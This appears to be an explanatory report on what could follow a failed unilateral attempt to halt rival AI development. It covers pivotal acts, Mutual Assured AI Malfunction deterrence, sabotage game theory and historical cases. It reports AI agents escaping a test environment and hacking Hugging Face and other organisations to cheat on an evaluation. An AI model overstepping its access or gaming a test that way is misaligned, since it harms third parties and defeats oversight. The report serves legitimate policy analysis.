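# Backlash and escalation after a failed unilateral attempt to end AI risk

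## What counts as a unilateral attempt to end AI risk, and how it can fail

A unilateral attempt to end AI risk is an attempt by one laboratory or state to stop rival AI development permanently without the rivals' consent. No such attempt is publicly known. Strategists have debated the idea for about a decade, including whether a failed attempt would lead those it harmed to retaliate, hide their work, speed it up, or stop trusting agreements.

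Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its makers intend, even when it could do something else. People who seriously consider drastic action tend to believe that an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A reader who finds that far-fetched can still follow the strategy, because a backlash can happen as long as somebody powerful believes it and acts on it.

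### Why anyone would propose it

Even if a careful laboratory builds the first AGI and the AGI is aligned, the danger remains because everybody else is still working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that the chips that run AI systems are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. He guessed that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A safe AGI that stays inactive in its laboratory would not stop them.

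Suppose that each of five projects independently has a one-in-ten chance of causing the catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real projects share methods and staff, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. But at any given level of care, more projects mean more danger, because any one of them could cause the catastrophe.

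The conclusion is that the first builder should stop the rest, but this requires three further claims. Governments will not stop them, or not in time. A safe AGI in friendly hands could not simply shield the world from the next, unsafe one. The first builder is right about its own machine. Yudkowsky argued that if the powerful actors all voluntarily hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. Someone can accept that rivals are dangerous and still reject the conclusion, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch does in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), where he argues for many states and companies changing course together.

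MIRI (2017) had already set out the reasoning by working backwards from a good future. To choose its long-run future well, humanity needs a stable period in which to think and correct mistakes. Before that can begin, somebody has to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could build catastrophically dangerous AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Ending it takes a powerful technology, and MIRI thought the most likely source of one, soon enough, was an early AGI that its builders had set to a small number of concrete engineering tasks. The builders should give that AGI only the capabilities those tasks require, since every further capability makes alignment harder. MIRI presented this as the most plausible way things might go well, and allowed that there were others. From 2023 it shifted its emphasis to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human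 AI.

### The term "pivotal act"

Yudkowsky calls the kind of action that could end the acute risk period a pivotal act. He explained the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), the forum writer Raemon recalled hearing people discuss it only from 2020, and said it spread rapidly after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021.

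Under the strict definition, a pivotal action is one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky asked readers not to stretch the definition, because he expected people to defend a favourite project as pivotal because it helped a little. A theorem-proving machine would advance mathematics, which may help alignment research, but it would be one contribution among many. He contrasted this with an AI that copies human researchers into software, where they could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment. Those researchers would not exist without the AI, so that one action could decide the outcome.

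In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a pivotal act as a single very large task that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI. The best-known example is his suggestion to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI systems run. He said he was not advocating this and offered it as a mild overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would need. He also wrote that all the candidates he knew of were outside what people can respectably discuss. As a result, the public literature contains hardly any concrete plans, and anyone asking how a plan might fail has to reason about types of plan.

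The term has since been used more loosely. The explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?* defines it, as commonly used, as an action that significantly delays AI progress or limits who can build dangerous AI. Under that definition, a human attack on a single laboratory might count, whereas Yudkowsky meant an act that uses powerful AI. Raemon objected to applying the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Someone replied to his post with a compromise, that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for the time gained. For example, a six-year delay is enough if humanity has a second plan that works given six more years.

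Another participant in the same discussion wanted to drop the term. He argued that engineers make nuclear power stations safe through many layers of protection, and that talk of pivotal acts draws people towards heroics. The reply was that AGI is a new kind of event, and that a general rule about complex systems cannot settle whether it is an exception. Neither side has much evidence. The term is also awkward for studying failure because it describes a result, a problem the discussion overlooks. A pivotal act can sensibly be read as a single large action that ends, or very greatly reduces, the danger that someone will build AI that destroys humanity. An action that was meant to do this but did not is a failed attempt and does not count as a pivotal act under any definition, however much force went into it.

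### A laboratory or a state

The laboratory version depends on the laboratory's own AI. Yudkowsky argued that if a weak, obviously safe system could stop every rival, people could probably already do so without it. They cannot, because their rivals are about as capable and would resist. The laboratory must therefore wait for a system that can do what its staff could not, then trust it with a task in which a mistake could be fatal. MIRI listed the conditions a project should meet before anyone relies on it, including tight security, trustworthy command and a lead long enough to spend time on safety. In 2017 it believed that no existing project met them all. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a statement, made amid debate inside OpenAI, that no laboratory had solved alignment. Critch wrote in 2022 that no successful laboratory was oriented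 towards carrying out a pivotal act on its own.

A state could act before aligned AGI exists by using its intelligence services and armed forces. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a ladder of escalation from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical strikes on data centres. A state could also try to win the AI race and then dictate terms. Hendrycks et al. call that position a strategic monopoly. Other writers use the term decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

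A government makes a unilateral attempt to end AI risk when it sets out to stop all its rivals permanently. Most of what Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss falls short of that. In their own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter one another from bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. A government that damages one foreign project to preserve a balance is not trying to end AI risk, and neither is one that restricts chip exports.

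Motive makes it even harder to tell whether an attack counts as an attempt to end AI risk. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to others. A preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, can therefore come from self-interest. An attack by leaders who sincerely wanted to save humanity would also leave their own country as the only AI power. The attacked country could not check which motive had mattered more, and would probably assume it was self-interest.

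### Four ways to fail

This report excludes the case in which the AI that carries out the attempt proves to be unaligned and kills everyone, because there would be no backlash to study. It covers failures that leave people alive, angry and able to respond. The cases below are invented, and their effects are predictions based on the incentives, not measurements.

A plan can be discovered before anyone acts on it. For example, the board of a leading laboratory might approve a plan to disable its competitors' hardware as soon as its next model is capable of it, and an engineer might resign and give the memo to a newspaper. Every competitor would then know what the laboratory intended to do and roughly when. Trust would suffer most, but competitors would also have a reason to speed up, so as to be out of reach before the date in the memo, and to vet their own staff and restrict outside access.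 A company would be more likely to face a police raid or a government takeover than a missile strike. A state whose plan leaks is in greater danger, because its target may decide to strike first. Any such plan risks a leak because it needs many skilled people over years, and some of them will change their minds.

Now suppose that the plan stays secret but the execution goes wrong. A government's saboteurs release malicious software to spoil a foreign training run. The software spreads to a hospital network in a third country, patients die, and within two months investigators have traced it to the government responsible. The first consequence is likely to be retaliation, because there are victims, a culprit, and a public that wants an answer. The response depends heavily on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack well enough to act on it. A misfire can be dangerous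 even if nobody traces it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that difficulty in tracing AI-assisted attacks complicates the response and raises the risk of escalation between great powers, and a government under pressure may well punish the wrong suspect. If a laboratory's AI did the damage, outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had ordered the attack or had lost control of its system, and the two call for different responses.

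An attempt can also work as designed on the targets it reaches but miss others. Suppose a laboratory's AI permanently disables three of five rival projects, but misses a military programme it didn't know about and a loose group of volunteers who share their work openly. Yudkowsky anticipated this case, warning that even if a laboratory stopped Facebook's AI researchers, an eager open-source collaboration might still destroy the world a year later. The surviving projects have lost most of their competition and learned that someone is trying to disable them, so one would expect them mainly to race faster and become more secretive. They are also likely to be the ones that were already hardest to detect. If each project has a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe, as before, cutting five projects to two lowers the total chance from 41 to 19 per cent, provided that the two carry on as they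 were. If fear makes them hurry and the risk from each rises to one in four, the total is about 44 per cent, slightly worse than if nobody had acted. These figures are only illustrative, since no real values exist, but they show how a partly successful attempt can increase the overall risk.

The slowest kind of failure looks like success at first. A state might destroy every large AI data centre outside its borders in a single night, after which nobody else trains anything important for two years. But the scientists are still alive and their methods are in print. Governments that had left AI to private companies now fund it from their defence budgets and put the new sites where the attacker will have trouble finding or hitting them. All four effects would probably appear: retaliation within days, then hidden rebuilding, then a publicly funded race, and throughout, a refusal to sign anything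 the attacker proposes. Hiding the new sites would slow the rebuilding, since Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. The delay was enough if alignment researchers finished their work during it. Otherwise the world returns to the acute risk period with more hostility than before.

In practice, these categories would overlap. A botched attack that investigators trace may also have missed half its targets, and the survivors would then be rebuilding during an international crisis.

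### What evidence there is

There is no case to examine, so everything known about the aftermath of such an attempt comes from related subjects. Critics can check strategists' arguments for consistency, but not against an outcome. In formal models, the modeller specifies what each player wants and works out what it would do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, builds a series of such games for the research institute RAND and finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to the race could create conditions for cooperation. Such results depend heavily on the payoffs the modeller chose. War games use human players, which brings in anger and misunderstanding, but the players don't face the losses they would in a real conflict.

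Hendrycks and colleagues cite three episodes involving actual or proposed attacks on nuclear programmes. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but dropped the idea, and the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's enrichment plant. These episodes are the best evidence on how states behave when a rival nears a decisive weapon. But each concerned one country's programme, whereas AI development is spread over many companies in several countries, with customers who depend on it every day.

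A closer example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models working as agents broke out of a test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). The incident shows how the victim, the press and governments reacted when one AI company's systems attacked another AI company. But nobody had ordered the attack, and its aim was to improve a test score rather than to end AI risk.

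Physical attacks on computing sites have happened too. Kahn (2026) reported that Iranian strikes on three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March interrupted banking and payments. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* gives a slightly different account, saying that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and debris from a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. The strikes show how exposed data centres are, but they were wartime attacks on commercial cloud services, so they reveal very little about what a major AI power would do if someone tried to shut down its research for good.

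## Retaliation and escalation between states

A major power that found its AI research under attack would have to work out who was responsible, and why, before it could respond sensibly. The attacker would then have to decide how to react. Either government could misjudge the other at any of these points, and both would still be able to fight after a failed attack.

### From discovery to counter-attack

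In a hypothetical case, one state believes its rival is about to build a superintelligence that will kill everyone. Its hackers corrupt the rival's main training run, and its agents cut the power to two large data centres. A third site, unknown to the agents, keeps working.

A rival state notices a power cut immediately, but a corrupted training run may look like an ordinary engineering fault for weeks. Even after engineers find the tampering, they can't be sure they have found all of it. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that an attacker could stop a rival from trusting its own models for military work by planting malicious code in a training run, or merely by claiming to have done so. The rival may therefore believe the attack went deeper than it did.

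Attributing sabotage is already hard, and AI could make it harder. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that an advanced system could copy another country's coding and communication style, and that a swarm of autonomous agents might have no identifiable operator. An attacker could also hire local criminals to cut cables. Yet very few states are both able to attack a leading AI project and likely to want to. If somebody sabotaged an American project, officials in Washington would probably suspect China long before the forensic work was finished, and they could be wrong. Delaney says Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has little hope of competing any other way.

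The target must also decide why it was attacked. The most telling evidence is how the attacker treats its own laboratories, even if it truthfully says it acted to save everybody. Delaney argues that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. A China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself in return for an American slowdown, which would make a settlement easier. A state that closed its own laboratories on the day of the attack would be even more believable. But a state that needs its AI to police everyone else afterwards can't do this, so its target will see an ordinary bid for dominance.

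Possible responses range from sanctions to sabotage of the attacker's own projects to missile strikes. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Because AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, an attack on it may do more harm than the attacker intended, and the target may see it as more hostile than it was meant to be.

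After a failed attack, the target still has its armed forces and part of its AI programme. It could have done very little if the attack had succeeded completely and given the attacker a decisive strategic advantage. The target has also learned what the attacker is willing to do, and it expects a second attempt that will draw on the lessons of the first, so it has a reason to strike before then. The attacker can follow the same reasoning, which gives it a reason to attack again quickly. During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Two governments that would both prefer peace may still fight because each thinks that waiting is worse.

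A failed attack might also pass without escalation. It has probably killed fewer people than a thorough one would have, and if the public never hears of it, both governments can pretend that nothing happened. Whether they do depends heavily on whether the target thinks its survival is at stake, which is also the question that the main theory of AI sabotage depends on.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

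Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will routinely sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects. A rival that builds a superintelligence can dominate other states if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Other states therefore have reason to intervene whichever outcome they expect.

Rival states also have the means to disrupt a large AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists the weak points: data centres that cost billions and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, lax security at most laboratories, and a fragile supply chain for the best chips. Fixing these would take time and money that a racing country would rather spend on research. A large project can therefore continue only as long as its rivals tolerate it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this the default because it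 requires no treaty, and they compare it with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states should above all deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. In present-day research, AI still assists human staff. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. A state sabotaging a rival's AI project would escalate only if the rival carried on, and each escalation would also serve as a warning.

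This arrangement could be very unstable on its own, so under the proposal states should also tell each other in advance what they would attack and how far they would go. They should put data centres away from cities, avoid hardening them so heavily that only a missile could disable them, and develop inspections that let each side see what the other is doing. MAIM is both a prediction about how states will behave and advice on how to make that behaviour safer, and critics have often attacked one in response to a defence of the other.

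A unilateral attempt to end AI risk would destroy the balance that MAIM is meant to preserve. If the theory is right, the state that makes the attempt should expect other states to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a scenario in which the bid for dominance fails. The United States launches a crash programme to build superintelligence, and China does not sabotage it. The Americans keep control of their AI, but the programme produces neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China treats the programme as a severe escalation. The scenario is hypothetical, but its reasoning is sound enough, because a government that has seen a rival try for supremacy will plan for another attempt even if the first one failed.

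### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would behave as the theory predicts. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and compare each with the case of AI.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual, so no single step clearly calls for an attack |
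| The victim sees the missiles coming | States can hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| The victim knows who fired | An attacker can imitate someone else |
| The victim's weapons survive the first strike | Nobody knows whether they would survive an advanced AI attack |
| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the target can rebuild or move its training elsewhere |
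| Weapons do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

They judge the first three conditions and the last to be missing, and the other three to be in doubt.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous. The threat of sabotage can deter a country from pursuing a project even if nobody could identify the saboteur. This answers the objection about attribution as far as deterrence goes, but the victim could still retaliate against the wrong country.

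The two sides disagree about how precise a red line must be. Wildeford and Delaney expect what they call salami slicing, in which a country moves towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a red line and argue that it doesn't have to be precise. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying exactly what would trigger it, and that no rival has tested the threat. But if a vague American threat protects the power grid, it may also protect American data centres, and MAIM would then be a much weaker deterrent against the country most likely to provoke it.

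Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. The gap between rivals also matters, because if it stays small throughout, nobody gains a decisive advantage and there is little reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney noted that China was only about six months behind when they wrote, and that it could probably steal whatever it could not build.

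Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a more practical objection, arguing that the threat is not credible. Mazarr restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and misreadings would become likely.

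Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to premature attacks, but they blame the AI race itself. They argue that states would fear one another's AI projects even if nobody had proposed a deterrence strategy, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the confusion. They also reject the charge by Rehman and his colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and a state that sabotages it is defending itself. They have a fair point about the source of the fear, but it is less clear that public threats would calm it, since Mazarr worries that such threats give each side one more thing to watch for.

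If Mazarr is right that there are hundreds of targets, a conventional attack on a major power's AI industry would probably hit only some of them, and partial failure would be the normal result. Success would be easier if the industry depended on a few huge, vulnerable sites, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe, but only for as long as countries keep building that way. Stopping the most advanced project for a year, which may be all that MAIM requires, is much easier than stopping every project for good.

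Rehman and his colleagues also argued that MAIM would not deter a determined rival, because a country loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then. The rival has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions to other states, which "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what those steps are, or what the saboteur should do if the target retaliates first.

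Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how sabotage could escalate to missile strikes. A government-backed project might use thousands of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. If it became nearly immune to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. They imagine a state that fires on a site in the mistaken belief that its rival is training its most powerful system there, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. They add that MAIM only works if the people in charge already believe in it, and in a crisis one of them may not know about it.

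They did not conclude that states should give up on deterrence, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they could not say which risk was greater. Hendrycks and Khoja did not respond to this paper, although they argue elsewhere in their essay that heavy fortification would reveal a rival's hostile intentions. That seems doubtful, because companies have to protect their models against thieves anyway, and outsiders could not tell from the fortification alone which purpose it served.

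Delaney later divided the argument into three claims and gave each a rough probability. He put the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence at 70 per cent. He gave 60 per cent to the claim that China would then attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and another 60 per cent to the claim that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. An attack that delayed American AI by only two months would not satisfy the second claim, so his estimate does not distinguish failed attacks from no attack. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how easily a debate about whether sabotage works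 can leave out the consequences of failure.

### When leaders would strike first

Burdette and Demelash drew on the study of preventive war to examine three scenarios, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their assessment is considerably less alarming than MAIM's.

In the framework that Clark summarises in *Import AI 430*, leaders weigh four variables: how large and fast the coming shift in power will be, how well an attack or other preventive measure would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as unbearable demands once the rival is stronger. A preventive attack is most tempting when leaders expect a huge shift, think force would work with few losses, and believe the rival is bound to exploit its new strength.

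Beliefs about AI affect the first variable most. If leaders think AGI will spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, they can expect to catch up and face no deadline. The danger is highest if they expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for whoever develops AGI first. Clark pointed out that telling governments how powerful AI might become is responsible, but could also make them more likely to attack.

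Burdette and Demelash found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The result appears in both their working paper and the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Although the country that is behind has more to fear, the four variables suggest why it is less likely to attack. A country that already has AGI has better tools for an attack and faces an opponent that does not yet have them, so it may expect to succeed with tolerable losses. A country that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent, with less hope of stopping it and more reason to fear retaliation.

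Safety-minded strategists who discuss ending AI risk usually propose that the first builder of AGI stop everybody else. Outsiders would see this as an attack to preserve a monopoly, which is the kind of attack Burdette and Demelash consider relatively likely, even though the strategists' motive is different.

The same variables can describe the target after an attack has failed. The shift in power still threatens it, since the attacker's AI programme is presumably intact. It may seem to have less to lose by fighting, because peace has already broken down. Most importantly, it no longer has to guess whether conflict is coming. Only doubt that a counter-attack would work might hold it back, and it has good reason for that doubt if the attacker really does have AGI. This is consistent with the finding that war is unlikely in general, which concerns a world in which no one has attacked. A failed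 attempt changes several of the conditions that make war unlikely.

### Why both sides might choose sabotage

Root uses game theory to show how two countries can end up sabotaging each other even though both would gain from cooperation. His first model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. Both economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate such a game, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to "you".

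| | Rival leaves your AI programme alone | Rival sabotages it |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the rival's programme alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You sabotage it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, you get 4 by sabotaging its programme and 3 by holding back too. If the rival sabotages you, you get 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is better either way. The rival reasons the same way, so both countries sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

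The outcome depends on sabotage carrying little risk for the saboteur. Suppose the risk of war lowers a saboteur's payoff by k points whatever the other side does. Sabotage then yields 4 − k against a peaceful rival and 1 − k against a hostile one, so holding back is better in both cases once k is greater than 1. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether states will sabotage each other without an estimate of how much getting caught would hurt the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney's disagreement with the MAIM proposal was about the size of this penalty.

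Root also finds that the competition gets worse when a "wonder weapon" is possible, when countries can strike first, and when the game is repeated. The last result is more surprising, because repetition can often sustain cooperation by giving a country reason to behave well today to avoid punishment tomorrow. With the payoffs above, each country could threaten to respond to a single betrayal with permanent sabotage. If δ is the weight a country gives to the next round compared with this one, cooperation survives when 3/(1 − δ) is at least 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least one-third. If a breakthrough raises the reward for a successful betrayal from 4 to 10, δ must be at least seven-ninths. A country that thinks the contest may end with the next breakthrough will care too little about later rounds to meet that threshold.

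By contrast, risks that both countries share discourage sabotage, so cooperation is possible in Root's last model. If any sabotage, along with the hurried development it provokes, lowers each country's payoff by 2 points because it adds to the risk of catastrophe, sabotaging a peaceful rival now brings only 2. A country that trusts its rival should therefore hold back. But if the rival is going to attack, hitting back brings −1 and holding back brings −2. Peace and mutual sabotage are both stable, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival will too.

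A failed attempt would do most of its damage through retaliation and escalation between states. In a model of two cooperating countries, each is fairly sure of the other until one is caught trying to destroy the other's AI programme. The victim's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back next time is then unlikely to stay above one-half. Once it falls below that, sabotage becomes the victim's best choice, even though the dangers of AI have not changed and both countries would still be better off at peace. Real governments do not calculate like this, but the model shows how one attack can end cooperation that was in both countries' interests.

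Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related change to a game about racing. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because it is doubtful that the winner would dominate the losers, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In their revised table, however, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race is enough to favour racing. They partly recognise this, since they rely on deterrence and cooperation to make the rival less likely to race.

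### What states have done after cyberattacks

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were clearly less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. They were members of the public imagining an attack, and a president advised by generals might choose differently. Still, the result suggests that a government that wanted to hold back after a cyberattack would have some public support.

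Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how cyber operations work. It argues that a government often cannot retaliate in kind when it wants to, because it first needs access to a suitable network, which can take months or years to gain. The effects are uncertain and usually modest, and using a capability may reveal it. The harm from a typical cyberattack also does not justify a reply with bombs.

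That last reason depends on cyberattacks continuing to do limited harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces, very few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. States may have stayed calm because they have never suffered an attack severe enough to provoke them. The same record suggests that an attempt to end a rival's AI programme by hacking alone would probably fail, but that this failure would be less likely to start a war than most other failed attempts. If cyber sabotage rarely provokes retaliation, states have less to lose by using it, and in Root's model that makes mutual sabotage the equilibrium.

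War games offer evidence about officials and experts. Schneider also studied a series of American games held between 2011 and 2016, and found that players were reluctant to escalate in response to cyberattacks. More recent exercises at RAND deal with AGI directly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a format in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an acute crisis that is also a step toward a world transformed by AI. This format can show how officials reason with limited information, but testing whether a crisis would escalate also requires an opposing team that is free to make its own mistakes.

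The Stuxnet worm is the best historical test, because it was a covert attack on a programme that the attackers considered intolerable, Iran's nuclear programme, and it delayed that programme without ending it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and in June 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it.

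Iran's apparent retaliation for Stuxnet took the form of cyberattacks rather than missiles. Hackers working for Iranian companies flooded the websites of American banks with traffic between late 2011 and 2013, and the US Justice Department indicted seven of them in 2016. In August 2012, the Shamoon malware wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. A 2013 American intelligence document, later published by *The Intercept*, described the attacks on the banks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. It is unclear how much of this was a response to Stuxnet in particular, because sanctions and other cyberattacks had also angered Iran's government by then.

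Iran's retaliation was slow and mostly online, and no one is known to have died from it. For people who fear that any sabotage would lead to war, this is the most reassuring case available. It is an imperfect guide to AI, though, because Iran was far weaker than the countries it blamed and had no nuclear weapons, so it had good reason to be careful. China and the United States would have many more options against each other. The sabotage also did not settle the dispute. There had been no war by 2013, but years later the dispute led to open air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

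The research on cyber restraint does not cover physical attacks. Wildeford and Delaney observed that governments treat training an AI as a normal activity and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. That is less true since Iran's wartime strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026, which gave military planners an example of a state targeting commercial data centres.

Some analysts already discuss US attacks on Chinese AI projects. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has published a study of competition between the United States and China in a world where AGI is imminent or already exists. The analyst Jacob Stokes has written that in extreme circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China has finished building it. He warned that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general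 war. Chinese officials can read such proposals, so if a Chinese data centre burned down by accident, they would already have a reason to suspect the United States.

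## How governments and rival firms would respond to a laboratory

A laboratory that tried to shut down its rivals and failed would have no army to protect it. Its staff live under a government with police and courts, and it probably rents many of the computers its models run on. Its own government could therefore act against it within hours, without starting a war. The closest real evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents belonging to several laboratories entered other organisations' systems.

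### The response to the intrusions of 2026

After OpenAI announced in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents, according to Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. By October it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

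OpenAI also paused parts of its model development after the July attack, Axios reported. On 25 September it announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Politicians reacted quickly, but mostly by asking for information. By 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent Altman 16 questions. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had kept testing after detecting the agents' behaviour (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). Senator Bernie Sanders went further, announcing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules (Associated Press,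 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*).

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each and planned to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Early reports mentioned no penalty for developers that did not comply.

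These responses are weak evidence of how others would react to a failed attempt, because nobody intended to stop a rival. The research group METR concluded that the July attack was mainly about a test's scoring system, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Hugging Face therefore had little reason to expect a second, better-planned attack. Several of OpenAI's competitors had had similar accidents, which made it hard for them to demand that it close. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that American laboratories slow down together, Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Companies that had just lost their hardware to a deliberate attack would be much less willing to cooperate.

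The response in 2026 was probably milder than any a deliberate attacker could expect, so it is a better guide to which institutions would get involved and how long they would take than to how severe their response would be. California, for example, did not sue OpenAI until November, four months after the attack.

### What a deliberate attempt would bring at home

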